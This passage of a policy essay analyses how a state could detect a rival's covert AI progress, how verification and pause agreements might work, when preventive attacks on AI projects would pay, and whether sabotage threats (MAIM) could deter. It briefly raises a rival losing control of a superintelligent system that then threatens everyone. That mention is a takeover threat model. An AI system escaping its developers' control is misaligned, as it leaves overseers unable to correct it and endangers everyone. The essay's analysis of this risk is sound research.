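| One standard deviation | 1 year | 5 months | 3 months |

The closer estimates use equations from *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026). The rough formula gives longer delays because it sets the threshold too high when false alarms are fairly common. For one false alarm in ten years, it gives a threshold of ln 120, or 4.8, when 3 is enough. It is more reliable for estimating how the delay changes with the false alarm rate. For a shift of one standard deviation, making false alarms ten times rarer adds roughly four months, half of A's eight-month lead.

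Even the closer estimates are probably optimistic for AI. They assume that the indicator jumps and stays at its new level, that each month's noise is independent of the last, and that B knows both the normal pattern and the changed one. But AI has been improving throughout the period B would have to use as its baseline, and one new data centre could push the indicator up for many months in a row. The delays are also averages, so B would sometimes wait much longer.

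A gradual change is harder to detect than a sudden one. If the indicator rises by a tenth of a standard deviation each month, B needs 12 months to collect as much evidence as a sudden rise of one standard deviation would provide in about six, and the first three of those 12 months provide only 2% of it. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) develops the theory for changes that keep growing. If the shift grows exponentially, evidence eventually accumulates very fast, but by then B may have little time left to respond.

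A can also hide the change by keeping it small enough to pass for noise. Ramtin and colleagues consider an adversary who does this knowing how many false alarms the observer will accept. The average delay before detection can then grow in proportion to the time between false alarms, rather than to its logarithm. If B accepts one false alarm every ten years and A keeps the shift to about 0.13 standard deviations, B will take more than four and a half years on average to notice, even if it knows exactly what to look for.

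Hiding slows A down, but A may still gain more before B notices. If A's monthly gain is proportional to the size of the shift, A gains an average of about 6.4 units before the alarm with a shift of one standard deviation. With a shift of half a standard deviation it gains 8, because the alarm takes 16 months on average.

### What arms control counts as timely

Arms-control negotiators have long worked under a similar constraint and have accepted less than certainty. The foreword to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification acknowledges that total certainty is unobtainable and raises the question of how much evasion would matter militarily. In the 1980s, the American negotiator Paul Nitze gave what became a standard answer, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. He considered verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough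 to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Verification can meet this standard even if inspectors miss minor cheating.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has a more specific rule. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency should detect a diversion of nuclear material in about the time the state would need to turn it into parts for a weapon. The agency cautiously assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Inspectors must therefore check material more often the closer it is to being usable in a weapon.

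*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failures among the strongest inspection systems for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, enforcing treaties between the superpowers and monitoring test bans. These systems caught the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. Weaker, earlier systems missed some violations, especially the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on sites that governments had declared.

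Detection has sometimes come late. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned possession of Soviet SS-23 missiles after 1988. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) recounts that the United States learned only in 1990 that Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany had some of them. It was unclear whether this broke the treaty, because none of the three had signed it. By Nitze's standard, the delay mattered only if the missiles gave the Soviet Union an advantage that the United States could no longer undo.

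Timely detection is also useless without a response. One of the Foreign Service Journal's tests of an agreement is whether any remedy could reverse the damage in time. Deep Cuts, an arms-control research project, says the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes a similar standard for AI, under which inspectors would detect a violation before it gave a state any meaningful advantage. Hidden data centres would make this difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, write that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI had traced more than three-quarters of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to an owner but only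 15% to a site, though it had looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable if dangerous AI comes to need much less computing power. B's time to detect could then exceed any budget.

AI also lacks an agreed equivalent of the time needed to turn nuclear material into a weapon. That time depends on chemistry and engineering and changes slowly, whereas the equivalent for AI could shrink as states acquire more chips.

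### An agreement with a clock

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how fast that time might shrink. In his model, a leader and a follower agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. Gan works out how long one side would have to respond if the other secretly resumed.

Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The speed of progress depends on how capable the AI already is and on the square root of the computing power used for research, so four times the computing power doubles the speed. At full speed, a country goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months, including during the pause.

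The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows. If the follower's own research moves at a constant speed *a* and the leader stops when it is ahead by *G*, then:

*catch-up time* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) ÷ *δ*

In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. It needs 12 months, twice its original lag, to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own slower research.

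If the follower secretly resumes, the leader keeps its lead only if:

*time to detect + time to restart < follower's catch-up time*

If the pause is due to end before the leader could detect the project and restart, the left-hand side becomes the time remaining in the pause. To stay ahead afterwards, the leader must also advance at least as fast as the follower does through its own research.

State B worries about the opposite, that the leader will secretly resume. Gan's main example gives the follower 12 months to respond. In a variant, the leader's secret project becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as 12 months of full-speed work would have produced at the start.

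| When a country secretly resumes | Time for the follower to catch the leader | Time for the leader's project to become decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months | 12 months |
| After one year | 8.61 months | 7.02 months |
| After two years | 5.74 months | 3.86 months |

The capability gap is the same in every row, but the secret project closes it faster later in the pause because it has more computing power by then. After two years, the follower's own research runs four times as fast as at the start, but its catch-up time only halves because diffusion hasn't sped up. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret project would therefore protect the leader at the start of the pause but not a year later.

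Inspections can deter cheating even if they would probably miss it. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for getting caught, after which both start racing. With these payoffs, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. That figure depends heavily on the chosen payoffs, and the IAEA's glossary calls the deterrent effect of its inspections essentially impossible to quantify. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. B might accept those odds if it trusted A to weigh the outcomes as Gan does, but they are poor protection against a government that values dominance more highly.

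As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more intensive inspections to keep the chance of detection at 32%. Once the time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to them. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 10.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections keeps the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, and doubling it means the countries would never agree.

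Rivals with more equal computing power have less time to start an agreement. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could start at Gan's assumed inspection cost.

Gan presents the numbers as illustrations. He chose the payoffs himself and took the six-month lag and the 18-month journey from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it assumes only that computing power keeps growing while AI progress is paused. In the model, if the countries also froze their computing power, the follower's catch-up time would not shrink during the pause.

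A developer can also lose the lead without being dominated. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The last chance to respond effectively may therefore come later than Gan's deadline.

But Gan also assumes that every report of cheating is true, which makes the budget look easier to meet. Two years into the pause, B has 3.86 months to respond to a secret project by A. If B accepts only one false alarm per decade, it needs over six months to notice a project that raises its monthly indicator by one standard deviation. If B accepts one a year, it notices the same project after about 2.7 months, which leaves about five weeks to confirm the finding, decide and act.

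### Would AI analysts give B more time?

B could widen its warning window by using AI to get more information from each month's evidence of A's progress. Four independent indicators that each rise by half a standard deviation together carry as much information as one that rises by a full standard deviation. B would cut its average delay from 16 months to about six by combining them. AI could also find evidence that people overlook. DeepSeek published a detailed technical report several weeks before R1 surprised American officials, and a system that read every such report might have warned them.

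Faster processing helps less. If the evidence arrives once a month, analysing it in a minute instead of a week saves only a week.

Watching more indicators can even make B slower to notice a change. If B follows 100 indicators separately and each produces one false alarm per decade, B will have about ten false alarms a year. To reduce the total to one per decade, B must make each indicator's false alarms 100 times rarer. B will then take about 15 months on average, instead of six, to notice a shift of one standard deviation in a single indicator. B can avoid this delay by pooling its indicators, but only if A's progress shows up in many of them at once.

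A could use its own AI to hide. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a similar contest over secret nuclear programmes, in which the chance of detection depends on whether detection or concealment is ahead. It assumes a 50% chance when they are level. The comparison is discouraging for B, which would be searching with weaker AI than A was using to hide.

Confirming a warning and deciding how to respond are harder to speed up. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, argues that AI can flag unusual activity within seconds, but leaders must still judge what it means. When China held large military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, other governments could see the ships and aircraft but not whether Beijing was sending a political message or preparing for war. The commentary also cites the Soviet false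 alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995. Both times, leaders or officers had to reassess a warning before responding.

An earlier alarm may also tempt B to act before it understands what is happening. RSIS points out that governments need less confidence to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion, and that a rival may see the precaution as a threat. It suggests asking whether a response is visible, whether it can be reversed, and whether it creates commitments or limits later choices. B could quietly put more analysts on the problem after a weak warning, but sending its submarines to sea would be visible to A. If AI brings the alarm forward by two months and B responds two months sooner, B's leaders gain no extra time to check whether the alarm is false.

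## When would a state attack on uncertain warning?

State B may have to decide whether to attack A's AI projects before it knows whether they threaten it. By the time B has proof, an attack may no longer work, but attacking sooner may start a war over a danger that never existed. Political scientists have studied this choice mainly through cases in which a state seemed close to acquiring nuclear weapons.

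### Why a shift in power can cause war

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon gave two main reasons why they may fight anyway. Each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and can gain by exaggerating them. The two sides may also face a commitment problem, where a deal would be better for both than war but at least one would later have reason to break it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and predicts that both problems, especially commitment, will create a significant risk of war before any state develops it.

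Robert Powell showed in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) how a large, rapid shift in power can lead a declining state to attack. Suppose A and B share benefits worth 100 a year for ten years, and a war today would settle who gets all of them. Each side has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 20 by fighting. B can expect 480 from fighting now (half of 1,000, minus 20). If B waits a year, its chance of winning will drop to 10%, and A can then limit B to the 70 it could expect from fighting at that point (a tenth of the remaining 900, minus 20). Even if A gives B all of the first year's benefits, B ends up with 170. So B attacks now, although an equal split for ten years would have given each side 500.

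A would promise B that equal split to avoid a war, but B knows that once A is stronger, it will have no reason to keep the promise. The size and speed of the shift both matter. If B's chance of winning fell only to 45%, A could just manage to avoid war by giving B the first year's benefits. If B's chance fell from 50% to 10% in nine equal yearly steps, A could compensate B each year for that year's loss, and neither side would need to fight.

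Moving from a competitive lead to strategic dominance would be an extremely large shift in power. If it took several years, A would have time to make concessions that B could keep, such as territory, but if it took a few weeks, A could offer little except promises.

### What changes when the shift is hidden

In Powell's argument, the balance of power shifts whatever the two states do. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in "Known Unknowns" (2014), treat the shift as something the rising state chooses. If B could see A start a programme that would make A dominant, and B would lose less from war than from the shift, B's threat to attack would deter A from starting, so there would be no shift and no war. War becomes possible when B can't tell whether A has started, because A may go ahead in the hope that B won't notice, and B may attack a programme that doesn't exist. Debs and Monteiro explain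 the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 this way. Inspectors later found no active nuclear weapons programme there.

Attacks on a state that has no secret project can be common even when the evidence is fairly good. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A has a secret project that would make it dominant. B then sees a warning sign that would appear 80% of the time if the project existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. The chance that the project exists rises to 47%. If B attacked every time it was in this position, slightly more than half of its attacks would be mistakes.

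### A rule for attacking

Whether B should attack at 47% depends on what it stands to lose. Let *p* be the chance that A will reach dominance if B does nothing, *L* B's loss if that happens, *C* the cost of attacking and *s* the chance that an attack prevents a dominance that would otherwise have come. If B does nothing, its expected loss is *pL*. If it attacks, it pays *C* and still faces an expected loss of *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. Attacking is therefore better when:

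*C* < *p* × *s* × *L*

Dividing both sides by *sL* gives the lowest value of *p* at which an attack is worthwhile, *C*/(*sL*). *C* and *L* can be in any units, as long as both use the same ones.

| Cost of attacking (*C*) | Chance that it works (*s*) | Loss if A becomes dominant (*L*) | Attack pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 100 | 20% |
| 10 | 50% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 110 | 50% | 1,000 | 22% |
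| 110 | 50% | 100 | never |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 10% |

The first two rows differ only in how bad B expects A's dominance to be. B needs fairly good evidence before it attacks at 100 but almost none at 1,000, since no intelligence service could reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance. A government convinced that falling behind would destroy it could therefore use nearly any evidence to justify an attack.

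The third and fourth rows add the danger of nuclear war. If B would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war and an attack has a one-in-ten chance of starting one, the expected loss from attacking rises by 100. B's threshold then goes from 2% back up to 22%, and if B expects to lose only 100 from A's dominance, attacking is never worthwhile. A's second-strike capability thus gives its data centres some protection. The last row describes covert sabotage, which is less likely to succeed than a missile strike but carries such a small expected loss that B needs less evidence to try it.

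If Delaney is right that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome B's nuclear forces, B should lower its estimate of *p*.

### When waiting is better

The rule compares attacking now with never attacking, but B can also wait and decide later. Suppose B puts *p* at 30%, with *C*, *s* and *L* as in the table's first row, and will know in three months whether A is really heading for dominance. An attack today has an expected net benefit of 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 5, so it satisfies the rule. If waiting lowers the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 40%, the expected net benefit of waiting is 0.3 × (0.4 × 100 − 10) = 9, which is higher because B would then attack only if A is heading for dominance.

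Writing *s*′ for the later chance of success, B should wait if:

(1 − *p*) × *C* > *p* × (*s* − *s*′) × *L*

The left side is the expected saving from not attacking an innocent rival, and the right side is the expected loss from making a necessary attack less likely to work. In the example, the saving is 7 and the loss is 3. If the chance of success fell to 20% instead of 40%, the loss would be 9 and B should attack at once.

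A higher estimate of *L* also reverses the answer. If *L* is 1,000, a drop in the chance of success from 50% to 40% adds 30 to B's expected loss, far more than the 7 B avoids by waiting. Leaders who expect dominance to be catastrophic will therefore demand less evidence before attacking and be less willing to wait for more.

Three months of extra intelligence would rarely be conclusive. If it detected a real bid for dominance 80% of the time and raised a false alarm 10% of the time, waiting would be worth 6.5 instead of 9. That is still better than attacking immediately, but only slightly, and B can reduce false alarms further only by waiting longer.

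"A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War" (Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, 2016) models a state that may be developing nuclear weapons and a second state that sees the first's effort and progress imperfectly. The second state becomes willing to attack once it believes the programme is close to success. An earlier war might be unnecessary, because the programme might stall or its government might abandon it.

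This strategy depends on a good estimate of how close the programme is to succeeding. A government that had planned an attack around the CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb would have waited too long. B's task is harder because it doesn't know what level of AI would give A dominance.

Agreements to hold back would also be weakest when AGI seemed near, which is when an attack would look most attractive. In the game-theoretic model in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, inspections deter cheating less as rivals come to expect AGI soon, because less time is left to punish it.

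B can make waiting safer by reducing what it would lose if it guessed wrong. If dispersing its forces halves B's potential loss from 100 to 50, its threshold for attacking rises from 20% to 40%. RAND's *AGI Rideout* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) compares the AI race with nuclear history. In the 1950s, both superpowers feared a disarming surprise attack. By the late 1960s, their forces were much harder to destroy, so a leader who misjudged a crisis was less likely to lose everything.

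### What strikes on nuclear programmes achieved

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, although Iraq was probably years from a bomb. Israel attacked when it did because an attack would soon become more harmful. Menachem Begin's government explained that once the reactor was running, bombing it could spread radioactive material over the city.

The raid may have made the long-term danger worse. In "Revisiting Osirak" (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that Iraq had not yet fully committed to building them. After the raid, Saddam Hussein began a secret and much larger effort based on enriching uranium. By the 1991 Gulf War, this effort had brought Iraq close to being able to build a bomb, and foreign intelligence services had missed much of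 it. Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq might have reached that point sooner if it had also had a working reactor.

The rule leaves out this kind of reaction because it assumes that an attack can only lower the chance of dominance. Suppose A has a 10% chance of reaching dominance through an open, commercial effort. If an attack leads A to start a secret military project with a 15% chance, B is worse off even if the attack had no other downside for B.

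In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Syria neither retaliated openly nor, as far as outsiders know, rebuilt it. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb the site because American intelligence was confident that the building was a reactor but much less sure that it belonged to a weapons programme. The two allies had similar evidence but made different choices, probably in part because a Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel far more than it threatened the United States.

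In 2025, governments disagreed about how close Iran was to a nuclear weapon. American intelligence agencies said in March that Iran was not building one, although it had an unusually large stock of enriched uranium. Israel's government argued that time was running out and attacked on 13 June. The United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. In a leaked early assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, but the Pentagon soon estimated one to two years.

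The attack also made Iran's programme harder to monitor. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade, when the bombing began. Its inspectors lost access to the main sites and months later still could not verify where the uranium was. A state that delays a rival's programme by attacking it may therefore get less warning the next time.

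An attack on AI could have the same problems. A can copy a trained model to another site in advance, and its researchers will remember their methods even if B destroys their data centres. But a short delay might be worth more to B than it was to Israel, because A's threat to B depends on its lead, whereas Iran didn't have to stay ahead of anyone to build a bomb. If A leads by eight months and an attack delays it by six, its lead shrinks to two months.

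Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, but China had tested its first in 1964. When the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, it sounded out other governments about their reaction but never attacked. The United States had considered attacking China's programme before the 1964 test but decided against it, and a nuclear-armed China turned out to be far less reckless than some American officials had feared. Although nobody can know what an attack would have led to, the case suggests that a government may greatly overestimate what it will lose by holding back.

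### Who would attack whom?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply preventive-war theory to AGI. Their framework has four variables: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well the ways of preventing it would work, what a state would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes these variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, from the version of the paper that RAND published.

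The first three correspond roughly to the terms of the rule. The fourth adds the possibility that A becomes dominant but leaves B alone. If B sees only a one-in-four chance that, once dominant, A would attack it or make intolerable demands, B's expected loss falls to a quarter, and the threshold in the first row of the table rises from 20% to 80%.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. The odds of an attack rise if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and rise further if they expect these changes to come quickly and the first state to develop AGI to keep its advantage. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, leaders have less reason to fear falling behind permanently.

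*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* also finds that a state would be more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The earlier working paper finds the same for preventive war. So B may have more reason to fear an attack by A than A has to fear one by B.

There are good reasons to expect this. A state that already has AGI knows from experience what it can do, while its rival has to guess. It may also have better weapons and defences, which would reduce its losses from attacking and make an attack more likely to work. If A would lose 4 by attacking, has an 80% chance of success and would lose only 50 by sharing AGI, its threshold is 10%, half of B's.

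The clearest precedent suggests that a state would hold back, since the United States never attacked the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly. But the United States had so few bombs that it would have faced a long and very destructive war, whereas a leader in AI might believe that it could stop its rival with a single cyberattack.

Sabotage short of war could be more common than these conclusions suggest. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the rivalry between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding wonder weapons or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. These results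 follow largely from the payoffs the model assumes, and they don't show that the two countries actually face those payoffs. They are also compatible with a low risk of war, because a state might sabotage a rival's computers to avoid bombing them.

### What leaders believe

B's leaders will apply any such rule to their own estimates, which may be far from the truth. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers believe about AGI than on how fast it is actually approaching or what it would do. Even if AI could never disarm a nuclear power, a state might attack because its leaders feared that AI soon could.

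Beliefs can also make an attack less likely. Mueller points out that China's leaders might be content to let the United States develop AGI first if they expected to copy it and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. In either case, China would gain little by attacking American laboratories and more by spying on them.

The decision to attack also depends on whether leaders expect to be caught. B could not bomb A's data centres anonymously, but it might corrupt their software or bribe an engineer without leaving clear evidence. Mueller notes that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden, though attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. He adds that if a state has almost nothing to lose by attacking, even a tiny chance of success may be reason enough to try.

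Policy exercises offer some evidence for Mueller's view. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government after AGI had apparently arrived. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting edge to whoever had it first recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. The participants faced the same scenario, so the difference came largely from their beliefs. But an aggressive response need not mean an attack, and people in an exercise don't have to live with the consequences of a war.

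Another RAND team has designed a game called Breakwater to study preventive action directly. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) says the team wants to know when competitors would use cyberattacks or force to slow a rival's AI, how their beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The team offers initial observations and hypotheses from the first plays, which is appropriate because a few games can reveal a motive for attacking that analysts had overlooked but can't establish how often real governments would act on it.

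### Is a long race more dangerous than a fast one?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same collection that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of one another's abilities, intentions and limits. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten this period, which matters if the danger comes from governments acting on mistaken beliefs. Kreps also thinks AGI could help governments predict how a rival would interpret their actions, and so avoid wars that neither side wants.

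Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that speed is the problem because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security, and governments have less time to understand what is happening. The superpowers took years to develop the ideas, hotlines and diplomatic habits that made nuclear deterrence fairly stable, but Brundage writes that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might then feel compelled to strike first on incomplete information.

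Their disagreement depends partly on how much a faster race raises the risk of war each year. Suppose an ambiguous race has a 2% chance each year of causing a war. The total risk is 33% over 20 years and 10% over five. But if the faster race raises the yearly risk to 8%, five years of it are about as dangerous as 20 years of the slower one. In this example, Kreps's argument therefore works only if a race that is four times as fast is less than about four times as dangerous each year.

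Kreps also assumes that rivals can observe each other's progress reasonably well, through signs such as published evaluations and computing use. That assumption looks doubtful now that Anthropic has sped up its research while withholding much of the evidence. The race has sped up, but rivals can't see each other's progress any more clearly, which favours Brundage's side of the argument. Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's timetable, although AI still does much worse on work that calls for judgement.

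Slowing down would not help much by itself, however. The extra years would be valuable if B used them to improve its intelligence on A or protect its forces. Otherwise, B would only have longer in which to make a mistake.

Uncertainty might also hold leaders back. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that not knowing what AGI would do could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but that leaders may also avoid great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. The waiting rule gives one reason for restraint, since a government that expects to know more soon can avoid a needless war by holding off. Leaders also have a political reason to hold back, because the public will see the losses from an attack at once, but leaders may never be able to prove that it prevented anything.

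History suggests that this restraint depends heavily on the target. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and Israel attacked Iran in 2025 despite uncertainty, but neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Uncertainty would probably make B hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed A, but B would have much less reason to refrain from sabotage it could deny.

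## Can threats deter when no clear line marks the danger?

State B would rather stop A's bid for dominance with a threat than with an attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy for this in March 2025, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which B threatens to sabotage A's project. For the threat to work, A has to know roughly what would provoke B, but there is no obvious point in AI progress at which to draw the line.

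### The proposal in its own terms

The proposal assumes that no great power will accept a rival's monopoly on superintelligence. If A built a superintelligent system and kept control of it, A could overpower B. If A lost control, the system might threaten everyone. B's survival is in danger either way, so B has reason to disable the project before A finishes it. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three authors' article in TIME, calls a rival on the verge of superintelligence a national security emergency.

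B's possible responses form an escalation ladder. B could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. A has a chance to back down after each step, before B takes the next.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already close to this situation, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja give three reasons in their September 2025 reply to critics: leading AI projects need enormous data centres, most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Under the proposed policy, states would make this mutual vulnerability safer by discussing their limits, tying their threats to specific dangers, accepting inspections and not fortifying their data centres in ways that look like preparation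 for a bid for dominance.

The main red line that *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests is fully automated AI research, which the paper calls an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks, a co-author, later described this as thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. He expected it to last for months, giving rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the AGI race, explains why retaliation might come too late. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than:

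(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the other side, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of trying. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, the prize must exceed 1,020 to justify a strike when *π* is 50%, and 9,100 when it is 10%. The model of the AGI race leaves out this threat of retaliation because it assumes that the winner dominates the loser in every domain and the loser can't hit back. This assumption is disputed. If B's missile submarines would survive A's superintelligence, B could still retaliate and would have less need to sabotage A in advance.

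### Seven conditions for deterrence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, agrees that states will respond if a rival is building it. But David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), doubts that threats of sabotage would produce stable deterrence. The paper tests the proposal against seven conditions drawn from earlier research on deterrence.

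| Condition | Main difficulty for MAIM |
|---|---|
| A can't reach the dangerous outcome without crossing the line | Ordinary improvements in AI also bring automated research closer |
| B can monitor the line | B sees little of what happens inside A's laboratories |
| B can communicate the line clearly | Research becomes automated by degrees |
| B is believably able to carry out the threat | Sabotage may delay a project without stopping it |
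| B is believably willing to carry it out | An open attack could start a war |
| The threatened loss outweighs what A might gain | A may expect to gain lasting dominance |
| A's leaders respond to costs and benefits | Fear, ambition or domestic politics may lead them to gamble |

Abecassis considers the first three the proposal's biggest weakness. AI Frontiers published a separate critique of the second, which also creates a circular problem. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to help B obtain inspections, but B needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

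B could partly get around this problem by making its red line A's refusal to allow inspections. B can spot large data centres by satellite, and it would know if A turned its inspectors away. But it would then be threatening facilities that might be doing nothing dangerous. MIRI thinks this kind of coercion may be B's only option short of war, and points out that states have good reason to resist blackmail.

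### A late line or an early one

If B draws its line at fully automated research, it waits until A already has the systems that could produce dominance. Using the times given earlier for B's warning budget, B would need more than nine months to respond, including six to notice the change. That is fast enough if A needs two years to get from automated research to dominance, but too slow if A needs six months.

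Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of "months to years" fits the evidence better than Abecassis's worry that it could all be over in days or weeks. Their range includes cases where B could respond in time and cases where it couldn't, so it refutes the objection that B could never respond in time but doesn't show that B usually could. B would gain time by making its first response mild enough to need little confirmation, but it would still take six months to notice the change.

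An earlier line would give B more time but cover much more ordinary work. A developer that trains a better programming model also gets a better AI researcher, even if it never intended to. The developer can't reliably predict what the model will be able to do, and it can make a finished model more capable with further training or new tools. To keep A well away from automated research, B might therefore have to object to nearly every leading model A trains.

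If B had drawn its line at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI research, it could not have told whether Anthropic had crossed it, even with an inspector as good as METR inside the laboratory. METR's estimate for the company was close to that line but very uncertain.

B could also watch for particular dangerous abilities. The original proposal lists sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and automated research as critical capabilities. A rival that treated hacking as a red line might have considered it crossed when OpenAI rated its Astra model's hacking ability "critical". When a Lawfare interviewer suggested that superhuman ability in hacking or in making biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, Hendrycks said it would depend.

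*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found its participants also divided on whether red lines for autonomous research would work, and even supporters saw practical problems. One participant called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another explained that the more concrete a line is, the less closely it tracks the danger. For example, a limit on the number of chips allows more dangerous research each time A's methods become more efficient.

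Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line drawn at automated research might come too late, but reply that inspections set up to monitor it could also support earlier lines with wider safety margins. This is reasonable if the inspections are already running. If they aren't, B will have no other line to fall back on by about the time it discovers that its line was too late.

### Crossing a line in small steps

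A might never visibly cross any line. MIRI and *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, both warn about "salami slicing", in which a state approaches a forbidden goal in steps too small to justify a response. A might automate a little more of its research each month and enlarge its data centres a little each quarter, and B could never identify the month in which A broke the rules.

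Suppose A automates its research in ten steps, each of which raises its chance of reaching dominance by three percentage points. Suppose also that an attack does B 10 units of harm, works half the time, and prevents 100 units of harm to B if it works. By the rule in the previous section, B should attack only when A's chance of dominance is above 20%. No single step adds nearly that much. But a successful attack removes the danger built up over all the steps, so B should attack after the seventh, when the total reaches 21%.

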